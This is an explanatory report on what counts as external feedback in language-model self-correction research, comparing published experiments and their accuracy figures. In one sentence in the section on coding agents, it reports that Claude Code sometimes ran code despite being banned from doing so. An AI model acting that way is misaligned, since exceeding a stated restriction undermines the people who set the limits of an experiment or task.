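# What counts as external feedback in language model self-correction

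## How a self-correction loop works and where outside information can enter

A large language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes a reply to the text it receives. Self-correction means having such a model revise an answer it has already given. Many researchers took it up around 2023 to remove invented facts, bad reasoning and broken code from models' output. Part of the appeal, according to Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, is that revising an output needs no retraining and no access to the model's internals.

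Experiments described as self-correction give the model very different information. Some provide only its first answer and an instruction to look again. Others add the output of a program, a web page, a second model's opinion, or a statement that the answer was wrong. Correction that uses feedback from outside the model is called *extrinsic*, though researchers disagree about what counts as outside. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term *intrinsic* for correction in which the model has only the task, its own answer and its own abilities.

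Whether feedback counts as external matters because, as Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, a gain obtained with outside help does not show that a model can find its own mistakes. A programmer with a good set of tests may not care, since the tests will find the mistakes anyway. But someone who asks a model a question that nobody at hand can check needs to know what the model can do alone.

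### The loop

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, divide self-correction into three stages. First, the model writes an initial response. It then receives feedback, which is anything that reaches it after its first answer and bears on whether or how to change that answer. Finally, in refinement, a model writes a new answer from the task, the old answer and the feedback. Some loops skip the separate feedback stage and ask directly for a better answer. Stav and colleagues used this shorter form for logic puzzles and word games, and the longer form, with a written critique as feedback, for harder reasoning questions.

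One model can generate, critique and refine the output, or several models can share these steps. In Pan and colleagues' medical analogy, the language model is the patient, a critic model is the doctor who makes the diagnosis, and a refine model supplies the treatment.

A loop also needs a stop rule, which determines when the current answer becomes final. The simplest rule is to stop after a fixed number of rounds. A loop can also stop when a checker approves the answer, or when the model itself decides to keep it. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) used the model's own judgement when it had some models reply KEEP or CHANGE.

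### One faulty function and seven kinds of feedback

Suppose a user asks a model for a Python function that returns the median of a list, and the model writes this:

```python
def median(xs):
    xs = sorted(xs)
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The function sorts the list and returns the middle item. This is correct for a list of odd length, but a list of even length has two middle items, and the median is their average. Given [1, 3, 2, 5], the function returns 3 instead of 2.5.

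When the user asks the model to critique its own code, the model may notice that four numbers have no single middle one, miss the problem and approve the code, or change a line that was already correct. In each case, the critique contains only what the model could have worked out from the task and the code.

**An error trace.** A code interpreter runs code and returns the output. If the run fails, it returns an error trace, which shows the line where the run stopped and the type of error. The faulty median function never crashes, so the interpreter prints 3 without any sign that it is wrong. To get a trace, somebody has to state the expected result in a unit test, which is a short piece of code that calls a function on a chosen input and compares its output with that result. If the user supplies the test `assert median([1, 3, 2, 5]) == 2.5`, the run ends in an error at that line. The trace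 then reflects both the result of running the program and the user's knowledge of medians.

The model can also write the same test itself. The interpreter then only runs the code, and the expected value is the model's own belief. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) uses the same input in a worked example for a model to imitate. In the example, the model sorts the list in an interpreter, confirms that the length is even, averages the two middle numbers, and only then writes 2.5 as the expected output. A model that believed the answer was 3 would write a test that its faulty function passes.

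Retrieval means searching a collection of documents, or the web, and adding the passages found to the model's input. Here a search might return the Python documentation's *statistics* page, which defines the median of an even number of values as the average of the middle two and gives 4.0 for [1, 3, 5, 7]. The faulty function returns 5 for that list. The page contains nothing about the model's code, so the model still has to compare its code with the documentation.

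A second model, called a critic, can comment on the first model's answer. If the answer is a function that computes a median, the critic might write that it returns the upper of the two middle values whenever the list's length is even. The first model then begins its revision with the error already diagnosed.

**"Look at even lengths."** This hint from a person locates the fault and leaves the repair to the model.

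A message such as "Wrong, try again" gives the model only a verdict, which is one bit of information. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) told five models from 2024 and early 2025 only whether each of their answers to four-option mathematics questions was right or wrong. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 80.1% to 86.5% with the verdict, but fell to 79.1% when it revised without one. Yet it fixed only 33.4% of the answers marked wrong, about the same as the 33.3% expected from guessing among the three remaining options. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B fixed about 17%, fewer than guessing would, while DeepSeek-R1 did best at 41.3%. Much of the gain came from telling the models which answers were right, because they kept 97% to 99.9% of those. Since the verdict identifies the errors, the score can rise even if the model is bad at fixing them. The same bit would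 help less with the median function, because ruling out one program leaves an unlimited number of others.

### Five places where outside information can enter

All seven messages enter through the content of the feedback. Outside help can enter in four other places: the correction prompt, the stop rule, the choice among several answers, and the model's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

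The correction prompt, which tells the model to revise its answer, can contain more information about the task than the original request did. If a user first asks for a function that returns "the middle value" and later writes "check your function, remembering to average the two middle values of an even list", any improvement may come from the better instruction. Huang and colleagues found this problem in a published experiment that asked GPT-3.5 to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of the concepts, but the feedback pointed out the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues reran the experiment, correction raised coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the full requirement into the first prompt, the first answers covered 81.8% of the concepts, and the same correction procedure lowered coverage to 75.1%.

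Outside information can have an even larger effect through the stop rule, without adding anything to the feedback. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues used an oracle label, the known correct answer, only to end the loop as soon as the model was right. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters. Without the label, it fell to 38.1% after one round. The model never saw the label, but the stop rule prevented it from revising right answers. Accuracy therefore could not fall, and each extra round gave the model another chance to correct a wrong answer by luck. Kamoi and colleagues accordingly list oracle information in the stop condition separately from oracle information in the feedback.

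An outside stop rule can work without knowing the answer in advance. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 19 models tasks that a simple program can check, such as writing a text of an exact number of words that includes certain phrases. The program reported every remaining violation, and the loop ended when a draft had none or after eight revisions. The feedback was always complete and correct, but success also depended on the model's ability to act on it. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the small Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

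Accuracy can also rise without any correction when a system chooses among several answers. A user could have the model write a median function five times, run a unit test on each version, and keep one that passes. The test brings in outside information even if no model reads its result. A majority vote brings in no outside information but can still raise accuracy. In 2023 Huang and colleagues used GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, to test a multi-agent debate in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read each other's answers and revised their own. A single answer scored 76.7%, the debate scored 83.0% with nine responses per problem, and a plain majority vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%. A resampling baseline, in which the model answers afresh as many times as the loop calls it, therefore helps show whether extra attempts alone explain a gain.

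Outside information can also enter the weights during training, before the loop begins. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) used an answer checker to reward good revisions during training, then ran the trained model without it. A model trained this way on graded programs might check even lengths without any hint. Whether that checking counts as the model's own is disputed.

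### Measuring a correction

The basic measures are accuracy before and accuracy after, that is, the share of first answers and of final answers that are right. Between the two, each answer does one of four things: it stays right, stays wrong, changes from wrong to right, or changes from right to wrong. Only the changes move the score, so

net gain = share changed from wrong to right − share changed from right to wrong.

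Kumar and colleagues report that, before their training, their base model's revisions changed wrong answers to right ones on 4.6% of all problems in a mathematics set and right answers to wrong ones on 15.8%. Accuracy therefore fell from 52.6% to 41.4%.

Zhang also divides each count by the answers that could have changed in that direction. The recovery rate is the fraction of initially wrong answers that the revision fixes, and the harm rate is the fraction of initially right answers that it breaks. With *a* for the accuracy before,

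net gain = (1 − *a*) × recovery rate − *a* × harm rate.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 functions, 900 of them correct, and then revises them. If the revisions fix 60% of the faulty functions and break 8% of the correct ones, they fix 60 and break 72, leaving 888 correct, 12 fewer than before. If the model had started with 500 correct functions, the same rates would have fixed 300 and broken 40, leaving 760 correct. A more accurate model has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to break, so even a small harm rate can outweigh a high recovery rate.

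Zhang had Llama-3.1-70B revise its answers to 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. It corrected 122 of its 349 errors, about 35%, but changed 159 of its 2,921 right answers to wrong ones, about 5%. Accuracy fell from 89.3% to 88.2%. Revising every answer lowered accuracy for 20 of the 28 models tested on these questions.

Revision can also change many answers while barely changing accuracy. Stav and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 revise its answers without outside feedback in two experiments. On difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions, it changed 12.75% of all answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong, so accuracy fell by half a percentage point. On logic formulas, where a proposed solution is easy to check against the formula, it corrected 17.9% and made no right answers wrong.

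Even a change from wrong to right may be only a change in format. A grading program has to extract the final answer from the model's text, and if it can't, it usually marks the answer wrong. A second attempt that states the same answer in the expected format then looks like a correction. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) reports that such format repair accounts for most of the apparent self-correction in models of up to about 12 billion parameters (weights), and provisionally in one much larger model. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K after a single revision. Some of that gain may be format repair, because Zhang counts missing answers as wrong and 17.4% is very low for that model on school arithmetic.

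## First view: feedback is external if it comes from outside the model

A common way to decide whether feedback is external is by its source. Pan and colleagues set aside human feedback, because it takes labour and is rarely immediate, and focus on automated feedback. They divide this into self-feedback, which the model gives on its own output, and external feedback, for which they name four sources: other trained models, tools such as code interpreters, knowledge sources such as Wikipedia, and evaluation metrics, which are programs or formulas that score a text.

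Huang and colleagues made almost the same distinction two months later. They describe internal feedback as relying on the model's existing knowledge and parameters, and external feedback as coming from humans, other models, tools or knowledge sources. They don't list metrics, but they do count a verdict on whether an answer is correct as external feedback, and most of their argument depends on this.

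The two groups differ more over the word "self". Pan and colleagues' survey had "self-correction strategies" in its subtitle and covered correction with search engines and interpreters. Huang and colleagues recommended dropping "self" whenever the setting is not strictly intrinsic and writing something like "correction with external tools". When a journal published the survey in 2024, the subtitle used "automated correction strategies" instead.

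### The case for excluding outside help

Huang and colleagues defend the intrinsic setting partly because good feedback is unavailable in many real applications. Someone who already has the answers to a set of math problems has little reason to give those problems to a language model, so an experiment that uses the answers to guide self-correction describes a situation that rarely arises.

Supporters of this view also argue that only self-correction without outside feedback tests the model's own judgement, because the model then makes every decision to keep or change an answer. Luck or fixes to an answer's format can still raise the score, but the model can't use an answer key to decide which answers to change.

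Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer did not give the correct one in the first place. They suggest that a well-trained model's first answer is already about the best it can do for that prompt, and that an instruction to review it only adds text that may lead the model away from a good answer. This argument seems weaker for tasks where checking is much easier than solving, such as the logic formulas on which Stav and colleagues found large gains from intrinsic self-correction.

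### Results with and without the correct answer

Two papers from early 2023 had reported that models improved their reasoning by criticising themselves. In *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023) introduced RCI, a loop in which the model "Recursively Criticizes and Improves" its output. One prompt tells the model to find problems with its previous answer, and another tells it to improve the answer. With GPT-3.5, accuracy rose on all eight sets of arithmetic and common-sense questions. But a program compared each answer with the known correct one and ended the loop as soon as they matched, or after two rounds. Kim and colleagues disclose this and call the correct answers "external feedback". Their appendix shows that without this feedback, accuracy fell on seven of the eight sets.

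In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) let a model attempt a task several times. After each failure, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, which it could read during the next attempt. They tested this on 100 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia article. Between attempts, a program checked whether the answer exactly matched the reference answer and passed on whether it was correct. Shinn and colleagues write that the model corrected its mistakes "without access to the ground truth answer". This is true in that the model never read the answer, but the feedback still depended on it, so this too was an oracle label.

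Huang and colleagues reran both procedures later that year, with and without the label. They used the prompts from the two papers, adding only format instructions for the questions from Kim and colleagues' experiment. GPT-3.5 answered all 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, 1,221 questions from CommonSenseQA and, from memory, the same 100 HotpotQA questions. To save money, GPT-4 answered random samples of 200 questions from each of the two larger sets. Each model gave an answer, wrote feedback on it and answered again, for at most two rounds. When the label was used, the loop stopped at the first correct answer. Otherwise the model had to decide whether to keep its answer.

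Accuracy in percent, with Huang and colleagues' figures taken after two rounds:

| Questions | Model and experiment | First answer | Label stops the loop | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5, Kim and colleagues | 78.0 | 85.4 | 72.8 |
| GSM8K | GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GSM8K | GPT-4, Huang and colleagues | 95.5 | 97.5 | 89.0 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5, Kim and colleagues | 64.6 | 68.1 | 46.1 |
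| CommonSenseQA | GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| CommonSenseQA | GPT-4, Huang and colleagues | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5, Huang and colleagues | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 |
| HotpotQA | GPT-4, Huang and colleagues | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

In all eight rows, accuracy rose with the label and fell without it, but the evidence is stronger for some of the falls than for others. GPT-3.5 lost 34 points on CommonSenseQA over more than a thousand questions, far more than chance would explain. GPT-4's loss on the same set amounts to four questions out of 200, and GPT-3.5's loss on HotpotQA to a single question.

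According to Huang and colleagues, the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its answer about three quarters of the time, and it changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. It changed its answers far more often on CommonSenseQA. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the wrong options, which usually look somewhat relevant, so a model asked to reconsider can easily switch to one of them.

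The wording of the prompt may also explain part of the drop in accuracy. "Find problems with your answer" presupposes that there are problems. When the label controls the loop, this is always true, because the model gets the prompt only after a wrong answer. Without the label, it is false for every right answer, and about three quarters of GPT-3.5's first answers on CommonSenseQA were right. Huang and colleagues tested three wordings that were more neutral on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2, including one that told the model to assume that the answer "could be either correct or incorrect". GPT-4-Turbo then lost only between half a point and three points after two rounds. Llama-2 still lost at least 20 points on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA with every wording, which a leading question can't explain.

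These results are for models from 2023, and newer models do better under the same definition. Stav and colleagues tested five models from 2025 and 2026 on the open-answer questions in BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. With no tools, labels or human feedback, all five improved, from 1.4 points for Gemini 3 Pro to nearly 12 for DeepSeek V3.1. They did not compare this with resampling, so some of the gain may come from the extra attempt. Still, the claim in Huang and colleagues' title no longer holds for reasoning in general.

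### How much a stop rule can do by itself

On multiple-choice questions, much of the gain from using the label requires no judgement from the model. The following calculation is this report's own, not Huang and colleagues'. Suppose GPT-3.5 gives the first answer to each question in CommonSenseQA, which has five options per question, and a random-number generator then replaces it. After each wrong answer, the generator picks an untried option. The loop stops when the label shows that an answer is right, or after two rounds.

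- The first answers are right 75.8% of the time and wrong 24.2% of the time.
- In round one, four options remain for each wrong answer, so guessing fixes 24.2 × 1/4 = 6.05 points. Accuracy is now 81.85%.
- In round two, three options remain for the 18.15% still wrong, so guessing fixes 18.15 × 1/3 = 6.05 points. Accuracy is now 87.9%.

In general, with *k* options, a first accuracy of *a* and *r* rounds (at most *k* − 1),

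expected accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *r* / (*k* − 1).

Two rounds on five-option questions therefore fix half of all errors, and four rounds would bring any model to 100%.

GPT-3.5 gained 13.9 points to reach 89.7%. Random guessing with the same stop rule would be expected to gain 12.1 points, which is 1.8 points less, or about 22 questions. GPT-4 reached 85.5%, compared with 91.0% for random guessing. The shortfall is larger in Kim and colleagues' experiment, at 68.1% against 82.3%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions they also used, RCI went from 48.8% to 61.8%, while switching the answer whenever the loop continued would have scored 100%.

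A model can do worse than chance here because it can repeat a wrong answer, which the generator never does. The model is prompted to look for problems but isn't told that its answer didn't match the label. If it finds no problems and gives the same wrong option again, it wastes the round. Kim and colleagues also ran their model at temperature 0, where it always chooses the most likely next word, and this probably encouraged repetition. Huang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 at temperature 1, where answers vary more.

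None of this applies to GSM8K, where the answer can be any number and a random guess is almost never right. To go from 75.9% to 84.3%, GPT-3.5 had to correctly solve about a third of the problems it had first got wrong, and the label can't have supplied those solutions. The rise doesn't show that the critiques helped, though. Testing that would require a baseline that resamples answers without critiques and uses the same label to decide when to stop.

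Shinn and colleagues ran something close to this on HotpotQA. In their baselines, the model retried without reflecting and solved none of the questions it had failed the first time. With reflections, GPT-4 rose from 68% to 80% when it was given the relevant Wikipedia passages, and from 39% to 51% when it had to search for them. In a separate comparison, adding a written reflection raised accuracy by eight points more than only showing the model its previous attempt. The label determined which questions the model retried, but the reflections seem to have helped beyond that. The sample was only 100 questions, though, so eight points is eight questions. An exact-match check also rejects correct answers that are worded differently from the reference answer, so part of the gain may come from rephrasing.

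A gain obtained with an oracle label is therefore stronger evidence on some tasks than on others. On a task with two options, it is almost no evidence of reasoning, but on a task with open answers and a fair baseline, it can at least show that a model uses its own reflections once something else has found the error.

### The boundary around the model

Whether feedback comes from outside the model depends on what counts as part of the model, which neither Pan and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues define.

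If a second copy of the same model, started in a new conversation, criticises the faulty median function, its criticism is internal on Huang and colleagues' description, because it has the same parameters and knowledge as the copy that wrote the function. But it is also a separate run with different text in front of it, and one could reasonably call it another model. Pan and colleagues avoid the choice by putting debate among copies in its own category, next to self-refinement and external feedback, although their tables list its source of feedback as "language model". Huang and colleagues discuss debate as a possible way for models to correct themselves, but reject it for its results rather than its source, since a plain majority vote did better in their experiment. Classifying debate by source requires first deciding whether "the model" means a set of weights or a single conversation.

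Tests that the model writes for itself cause a different difficulty, because the feedback comes from both the interpreter, which supplies the result, and the model, which supplies the expected value. Pan and colleagues' tables classify methods that use such tests in both ways. CodeT, which has a model write several programs along with tests and picks the program by their agreement, appears under "program executor". Reflexion, whose programming experiments also run tests written by the model, appears under "language model". Each entry is defensible, but no single rule about self-written tests would produce both.

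The correction prompt also comes from outside the model, since a person wrote it. If every human sentence counted as external feedback, no published experiment would be intrinsic. The natural solution is to exempt a prompt that stays the same for every question, since it can't point to a particular mistake. Huang and colleagues appear to assume this, but in their own results the wording of a fixed prompt still affected accuracy. With three fixed wordings that contained nothing about the question, Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K after one round ranged from 43.5% to 58.0%. They concede that a search for better prompts "may inadvertently rely on external feedback". A researcher who tries fifty wordings on questions with known answers and keeps the one that scores best has used those answers to choose the prompt. A fixed prompt can also state a requirement that the original request left out, as in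 Huang and colleagues' experiment on writing sentences from given concepts.

The stop rule is easy to overlook for a similar reason. The definition concerns feedback, and the label in RCI never reached the model as a message. Pan and colleagues list RCI under "language model", with computer tasks as its application. That fits the critiques, which the model wrote, but the entry omits that RCI used an answer key to determine when to stop on the reasoning questions. To exclude such cases, the definition has to cover everything that influences the final answer, including the stop rule. Huang and colleagues apply it that way by requiring the model to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

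The word "source" is ambiguous in several of these cases. It can mean whoever wrote the feedback or whatever the information in it depends on. When a model simply critiques its own answer, the two are the same, since the model wrote the critique and used only what it knew. In Reflexion's HotpotQA experiment, the model wrote every reflection, but it did so because a program had checked its answer against the reference answer, so the two differ.

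### How the definition has fared since

The definition by source is still in use, with small changes in wording that sometimes change whether feedback counts as external. Stav and colleagues stay closest to Huang and colleagues' definition. They count retrieval, search, the output of running code, humans and other models as external signals, and they explicitly exclude oracle labels, which settles how to classify RCI.

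*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a later survey that covers training as well as correction, sorts automated feedback into five kinds: the model's own judgement, trained models, predefined rules, knowledge and tools. It again treats human feedback separately. The rules include the accuracy checks that DeepSeek used to train R1. In a correction loop, a rule that compares an answer with the known correct one would be an oracle label. Wu's list has no separate category for these labels, so someone could use it without noticing the difference between a rule that checks an answer's format and one that checks whether the answer is true.

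*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), an October paper about how models explain their own errors, refers to "intrinsic, feedback-free self-correction". Taken literally, this is narrower than what Huang and colleagues tested, because the models in their study received their own feedback. The phrase is probably shorthand for "free of external feedback".

*Beyond Output Critique* (2026) defines intrinsic self-correction as a model working from its own feedback without external signals "or additional training". Pan and colleagues and Huang and colleagues did not state the condition about training. In the paper's method, a model first writes an abstract description of the task and then uses it to guide the revision. Smaller models, which struggle to write useful feedback, can use descriptions written by larger ones. The correction is intrinsic when a large model uses its own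 description, but when a smaller model uses that description, it is getting help from another model, which Huang and colleagues would call external.

Authors also disagree about how to classify Reflexion. *Beyond Output Critique* mentions it in a discussion of intrinsic self-correction, and Pan and colleagues list it under feedback from the language model. Huang and colleagues criticise it for using oracle labels. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026), in *More Yap Less Meaning*, discuss it with extrinsic methods because it turns outside evaluation signals into written reflections. Reflexion accepts several kinds of signal, and its household-task experiments used either a simple hand-written rule or the model's own evaluation to decide when to reflect, so a single label for the whole paper will be wrong for some of its experiments.

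Igitkhanian and Arakelyan list knowledge sources, tools and metrics as extrinsic feedback, but don't mention humans or other models. Their experiment is hard to place on any list. They gave arithmetic and logic questions to eight small models, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and picked out the wrong answers. Each model then saw its faulty reasoning and the correct answer, and wrote a hint that was meant to help without revealing the answer. If a hint leaked the answer, the model had to write a new one, and after three failures a program masked the answer. The model then tried the question again with its own hint. Accuracy rose by only 4.4 points on average.

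Igitkhanian and Arakelyan describe the set-up as both intrinsic and extrinsic, because the model wrote the hint, but only after reading the answer. As in RCI, the label also kept right answers out of the loop, so they couldn't be changed to wrong ones. Some of the 4.4-point gain may come from the second attempt alone. Igitkhanian and Arakelyan treat this small gain as an upper bound, arguing that a model that can't explain its error with the correct answer in view is unlikely to find the error without it. This is plausible for models of that size, but the gain may not be a true upper bound, because a model might be able to fix its own mistake and still be poor at writing a hint that doesn't reveal the answer.

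## Second view: what matters is whether the first attempt had the same information

The models in Igitkhanian and Arakelyan's experiment saw the correct answer before they wrote their hints, but not before their first attempt. Kamoi and colleagues base their classification on this kind of difference. They ask where feedback comes from, and also whether the first attempt could have used the same information. If it could have but didn't, the second answer may be better only because the first attempt lacked that information.

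They define self-correction broadly, as any loop in which language models refine a model's answer at the time of use, with or without outside help. But they are stricter about what an experiment with such a loop can prove.

### Three questions and a fair start

According to Kamoi and colleagues, papers often ask whether models can correct their own mistakes without separating three questions:

1. Can a model improve its best-possible initial response using only its inherent capabilities?
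2. Can it improve its best-possible initial response with help from external information?
3. Is the final answer better than what other methods produce?

A *best-possible initial response* is one the model writes with its best effort, using all the information available to the correction step, including anything from tools, documents or extra training. It doesn't have to be the best answer the model could ever give.

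Each question needs a different experiment. The first requires *information symmetry*, meaning that the same model works with the same information in both steps. The second allows extra information in the correction step, but the first answer must still be the best possible. For both questions, comparing accuracy before and after correction is enough. The third allows a weak first answer, since only the final one matters, but it requires a comparison with strong alternatives that use similar compute, such as a majority vote over many answers.

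Researchers can switch between these questions within one paper without saying so. Kim and colleagues compared RCI's revised arithmetic answers only with the initial answers, which suits the first question. On a set of computer tasks, they compared RCI with other methods, which suits the third question.

Kamoi and colleagues derive four classes of single-model loops from these requirements. *Intrinsic* self-correction has information symmetry. Their example is Chain-of-Verification, in which a model answers a request such as "Name some politicians who were born in NY" and then checks each name separately. The model uses no new information for the checks, and checking one name is easier than producing a correct list.

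In *fair-asymmetric* self-correction, the correction step adds information, but the first attempt has already used as much of it as it could. Kamoi and colleagues put Self-Debug in this class because the model revises a program after seeing what happened when the program ran. In *unfair-asymmetric* self-correction, the first attempt lacks information it could have used. RARR, for instance, searches the web to check answers that the model wrote without searching. The last class, *unrealistic*, covers methods that use information nobody would have in practice, such as the answer key used to decide when to stop RCI on reasoning questions.

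Kamoi and colleagues treat cross-model correction as a separate case. In REFINER, a small, specially trained model criticises GPT-3.5's reasoning. Any gain may come from the smaller model's abilities, so the experiment can't show that GPT-3.5 improves its own best answer. It can still show that the combination beats other methods.

Intrinsic self-correction is supposed to be a kind of fair self-correction, but the classes are less tidy in use. Self-Refine, which Madaan and colleagues introduced in 2023, has a model write feedback on its own output and then revise it. Kamoi and colleagues' overview of published work lists the method as intrinsic but marks its first prompts as weak, which makes the comparison with the first answer unfair.

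### Why an interpreter counts as fair and a search engine does not

An interpreter has no output to show the model until the model has written a median function to run. A search engine can help earlier, because the user could look up the definition of a median and include it in the original request. Kamoi and colleagues therefore accept experiments that use an interpreter only for correction, reasoning that it can't easily be used to improve the first answer. They reject experiments that use a search engine only for correction, at least as evidence on the first two questions.

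A single message can contain both kinds of information. If the faulty median function fails the user's test, the message might report that it returned 3 for [1, 3, 2, 5] instead of 2.5. The returned value was available only after the function had been written and run, but the user knew from the start that the answer should be 2.5. By Kamoi and colleagues' rule, a fair experiment would include the test in the first prompt and add only the result of the run at the correction step.

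In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) show how much the content of such a message can matter. Two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and Llama-3.1-8B, planned commands for 50 text adventure games. If a plan failed, a program returned feedback and the model tried again, with at most four calls per game.

| Feedback after an invalid command | Games won, Qwen | Games won, Llama |
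|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 28% | 16% |
| Position and text of the rejected command | 36% | 18% |
| The same, plus up to 12 commands the game would accept | 72% | 58% |

In one game, a model planned to open a chest that was already open and then "take spork". The feedback listed "take spork from type 4 chest", and the model used that wording in its next plan and won. Most of the gain therefore came from being shown valid commands. Ray and Goyal's experiment answers their question about what a checking program should report, but it doesn't show how well the models would have done with a list of valid commands from the start.

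Kamoi and colleagues concede that the case against search engines has an exception, because an answer can supply better search terms. If a model names the wrong author for a book, a search for that author may lead to a page that exposes the mistake, while a search based on the original question may not. Like the interpreter, the search engine then provides information that the first attempt could not easily have had.

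The claim about interpreters no longer holds well, because coding agents often run code before they have an answer. In these systems, a model reads files, edits code and runs commands over many steps. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, examined 7,745 records of agents fixing bugs in real software and found an average of 8.8 test runs per task. Some runs come before the first edit, when the agent tries to reproduce the reported bug. In a separate experiment, Claude Code did this in 55% of its successful repairs.

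In that experiment, Lin and colleagues also measured how much running code helped, by giving agents 200 bugs to fix with and without permission to run the project's code. Claude Code, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, fixed 65.5% with permission and 63.5% without. Codex, using GPT-5.2, fixed 74% and 73.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes ran code despite the ban, but a stricter block on 100 of the bugs gave a similar result, 63% against 67%. The small effect doesn't support Kamoi and colleagues, because the ban covered the whole process, including any correction. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that an interpreter helps with correction but not with first answers.

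Running code helps on competition mathematics before there is any answer to correct. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) compared text-only reasoning with reasoning that could include running Python. Running code significantly raised pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts, on all four problem sets. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that derived a candidate value of √3 from a simple case, tested it numerically in an interpreter, and then turned to a proof.

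An experiment that withholds the interpreter until the correction step would therefore now be unfair on problems like these. In 2024, Kamoi and colleagues accepted this design for school arithmetic problems in CRITIC, a loop that checks answers with tools. The same rule can give a different result later, because "no easy way" depends on what models can do with a tool at the time.

An agent's first answer is also hard to identify. If it is the agent's first edit, the test runs that follow are feedback for correction. If it is the final patch the agent submits, those runs helped produce the first answer, and no correction has taken place yet.

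### Instructions as a source of information

Even without a tool, a prompt can give the correction step information that the first attempt lacked. The clearest case is Self-Refine's experiment on writing sentences from given concepts. Madaan and colleagues reported that self-correction raised coverage of the concepts from 44.0% to 67.0%, but only their feedback step made it clear that every concept had to appear.

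Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 and then added one instruction to the first prompt, to write a paragraph "that includes *ALL* of the above concepts".

| Experiment | First answer | After self-correction |
|---|---|---|
| Madaan and colleagues, original result | 44.0 | 67.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, original prompts | 53.0 | 61.1 |
| Huang and colleagues, complete first prompt | 81.8 | 75.1 |

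In Huang and colleagues' runs, the extra instruction added 28.8 points with one call to the model, while self-correction with the original prompts added 8.1 points with seven calls. Self-correction did get more of the concepts into the final texts, but stating the task properly would have added more.

Kamoi and colleagues found worse first prompts elsewhere in Self-Refine. For a task that called for interesting and engaging conversational replies, the first prompt described the desired reply as "not interesting" and "not very engaging", while the feedback prompt scored the reply on how interesting and engaging it was. In another task, turning positive reviews into negative ones, some of the worked examples for the first answer only toned a review down from "very positive" to "positive", while the examples for the refinement step all showed the full reversal.

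Research on "moral self-correction", in which models revise biased or offensive output, has a similar problem. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models*, call correction intrinsic when it relies only on prompts that state the desired goal. Their questions come from BBQ, a test of social bias, and don't contain enough information to answer. One describes two friends only by their sexual orientation and asks which probably takes good care of children. The correct choice for all of these questions is that one can't tell.

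The baseline prompt contained only the question and its options. The intrinsic loop added a human-written sentence, "Please ensure that your answer is unbiased and does not rely on stereotypes", and later asked the model to review its answer. With Mistral-7B, a small model, accuracy on questions about age was 58.6% for the baseline and 87.0% at the end of the loop. Because the added sentence is the same for every question, it could count as a fixed prompt rather than external feedback under a definition based on source. But every answer in this set that relies on a stereotype is wrong, so the sentence comes close to giving the model the right option.

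The sentence also reached the model before its first answer. Liu and colleagues' results for Gemma-7B, another small model, make it possible to separate the sentence from the revisions:

| Questions about | Without the sentence | First answer with it | After the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 37% | 47% | 47% |
| Gender | 30% | 35% | 32% |
| Age | 9% | 11% | 11% |

All of Gemma's improvement came from the instruction, and reviewing its answers added nothing. Someone who compared only the baseline with the result at the end of the loop would have attributed the whole gain to self-correction.

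An instruction can also convey information without stating a requirement or favouring an answer. In *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), each model answered 60 practical cases and then received a "self-correction prompt" asking it to reconsider "from the perspective of causal relationships". The experiment suits its purpose, which was to test whether a small cue would restore caution that a model had dropped. But the cue indicates what kind of mistake to look for, so crediting the model with finding the mistake itself would require a baseline with the same cue in the first prompt.

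Stav and colleagues tried to rule out this problem. They cite Kamoi and colleagues' criticism and say they checked that their correction prompts added no new task information or constraints. In their logic task, both prompts require values that satisfy every clause of a formula, but only the correction prompt includes advice to check the clauses one by one. This advice is about method, and the model could have checked them this way without being told to. But the first prompt could have included the same advice, and some of Mistral Large's rise from 34.6% to 65.0% may be due to it.

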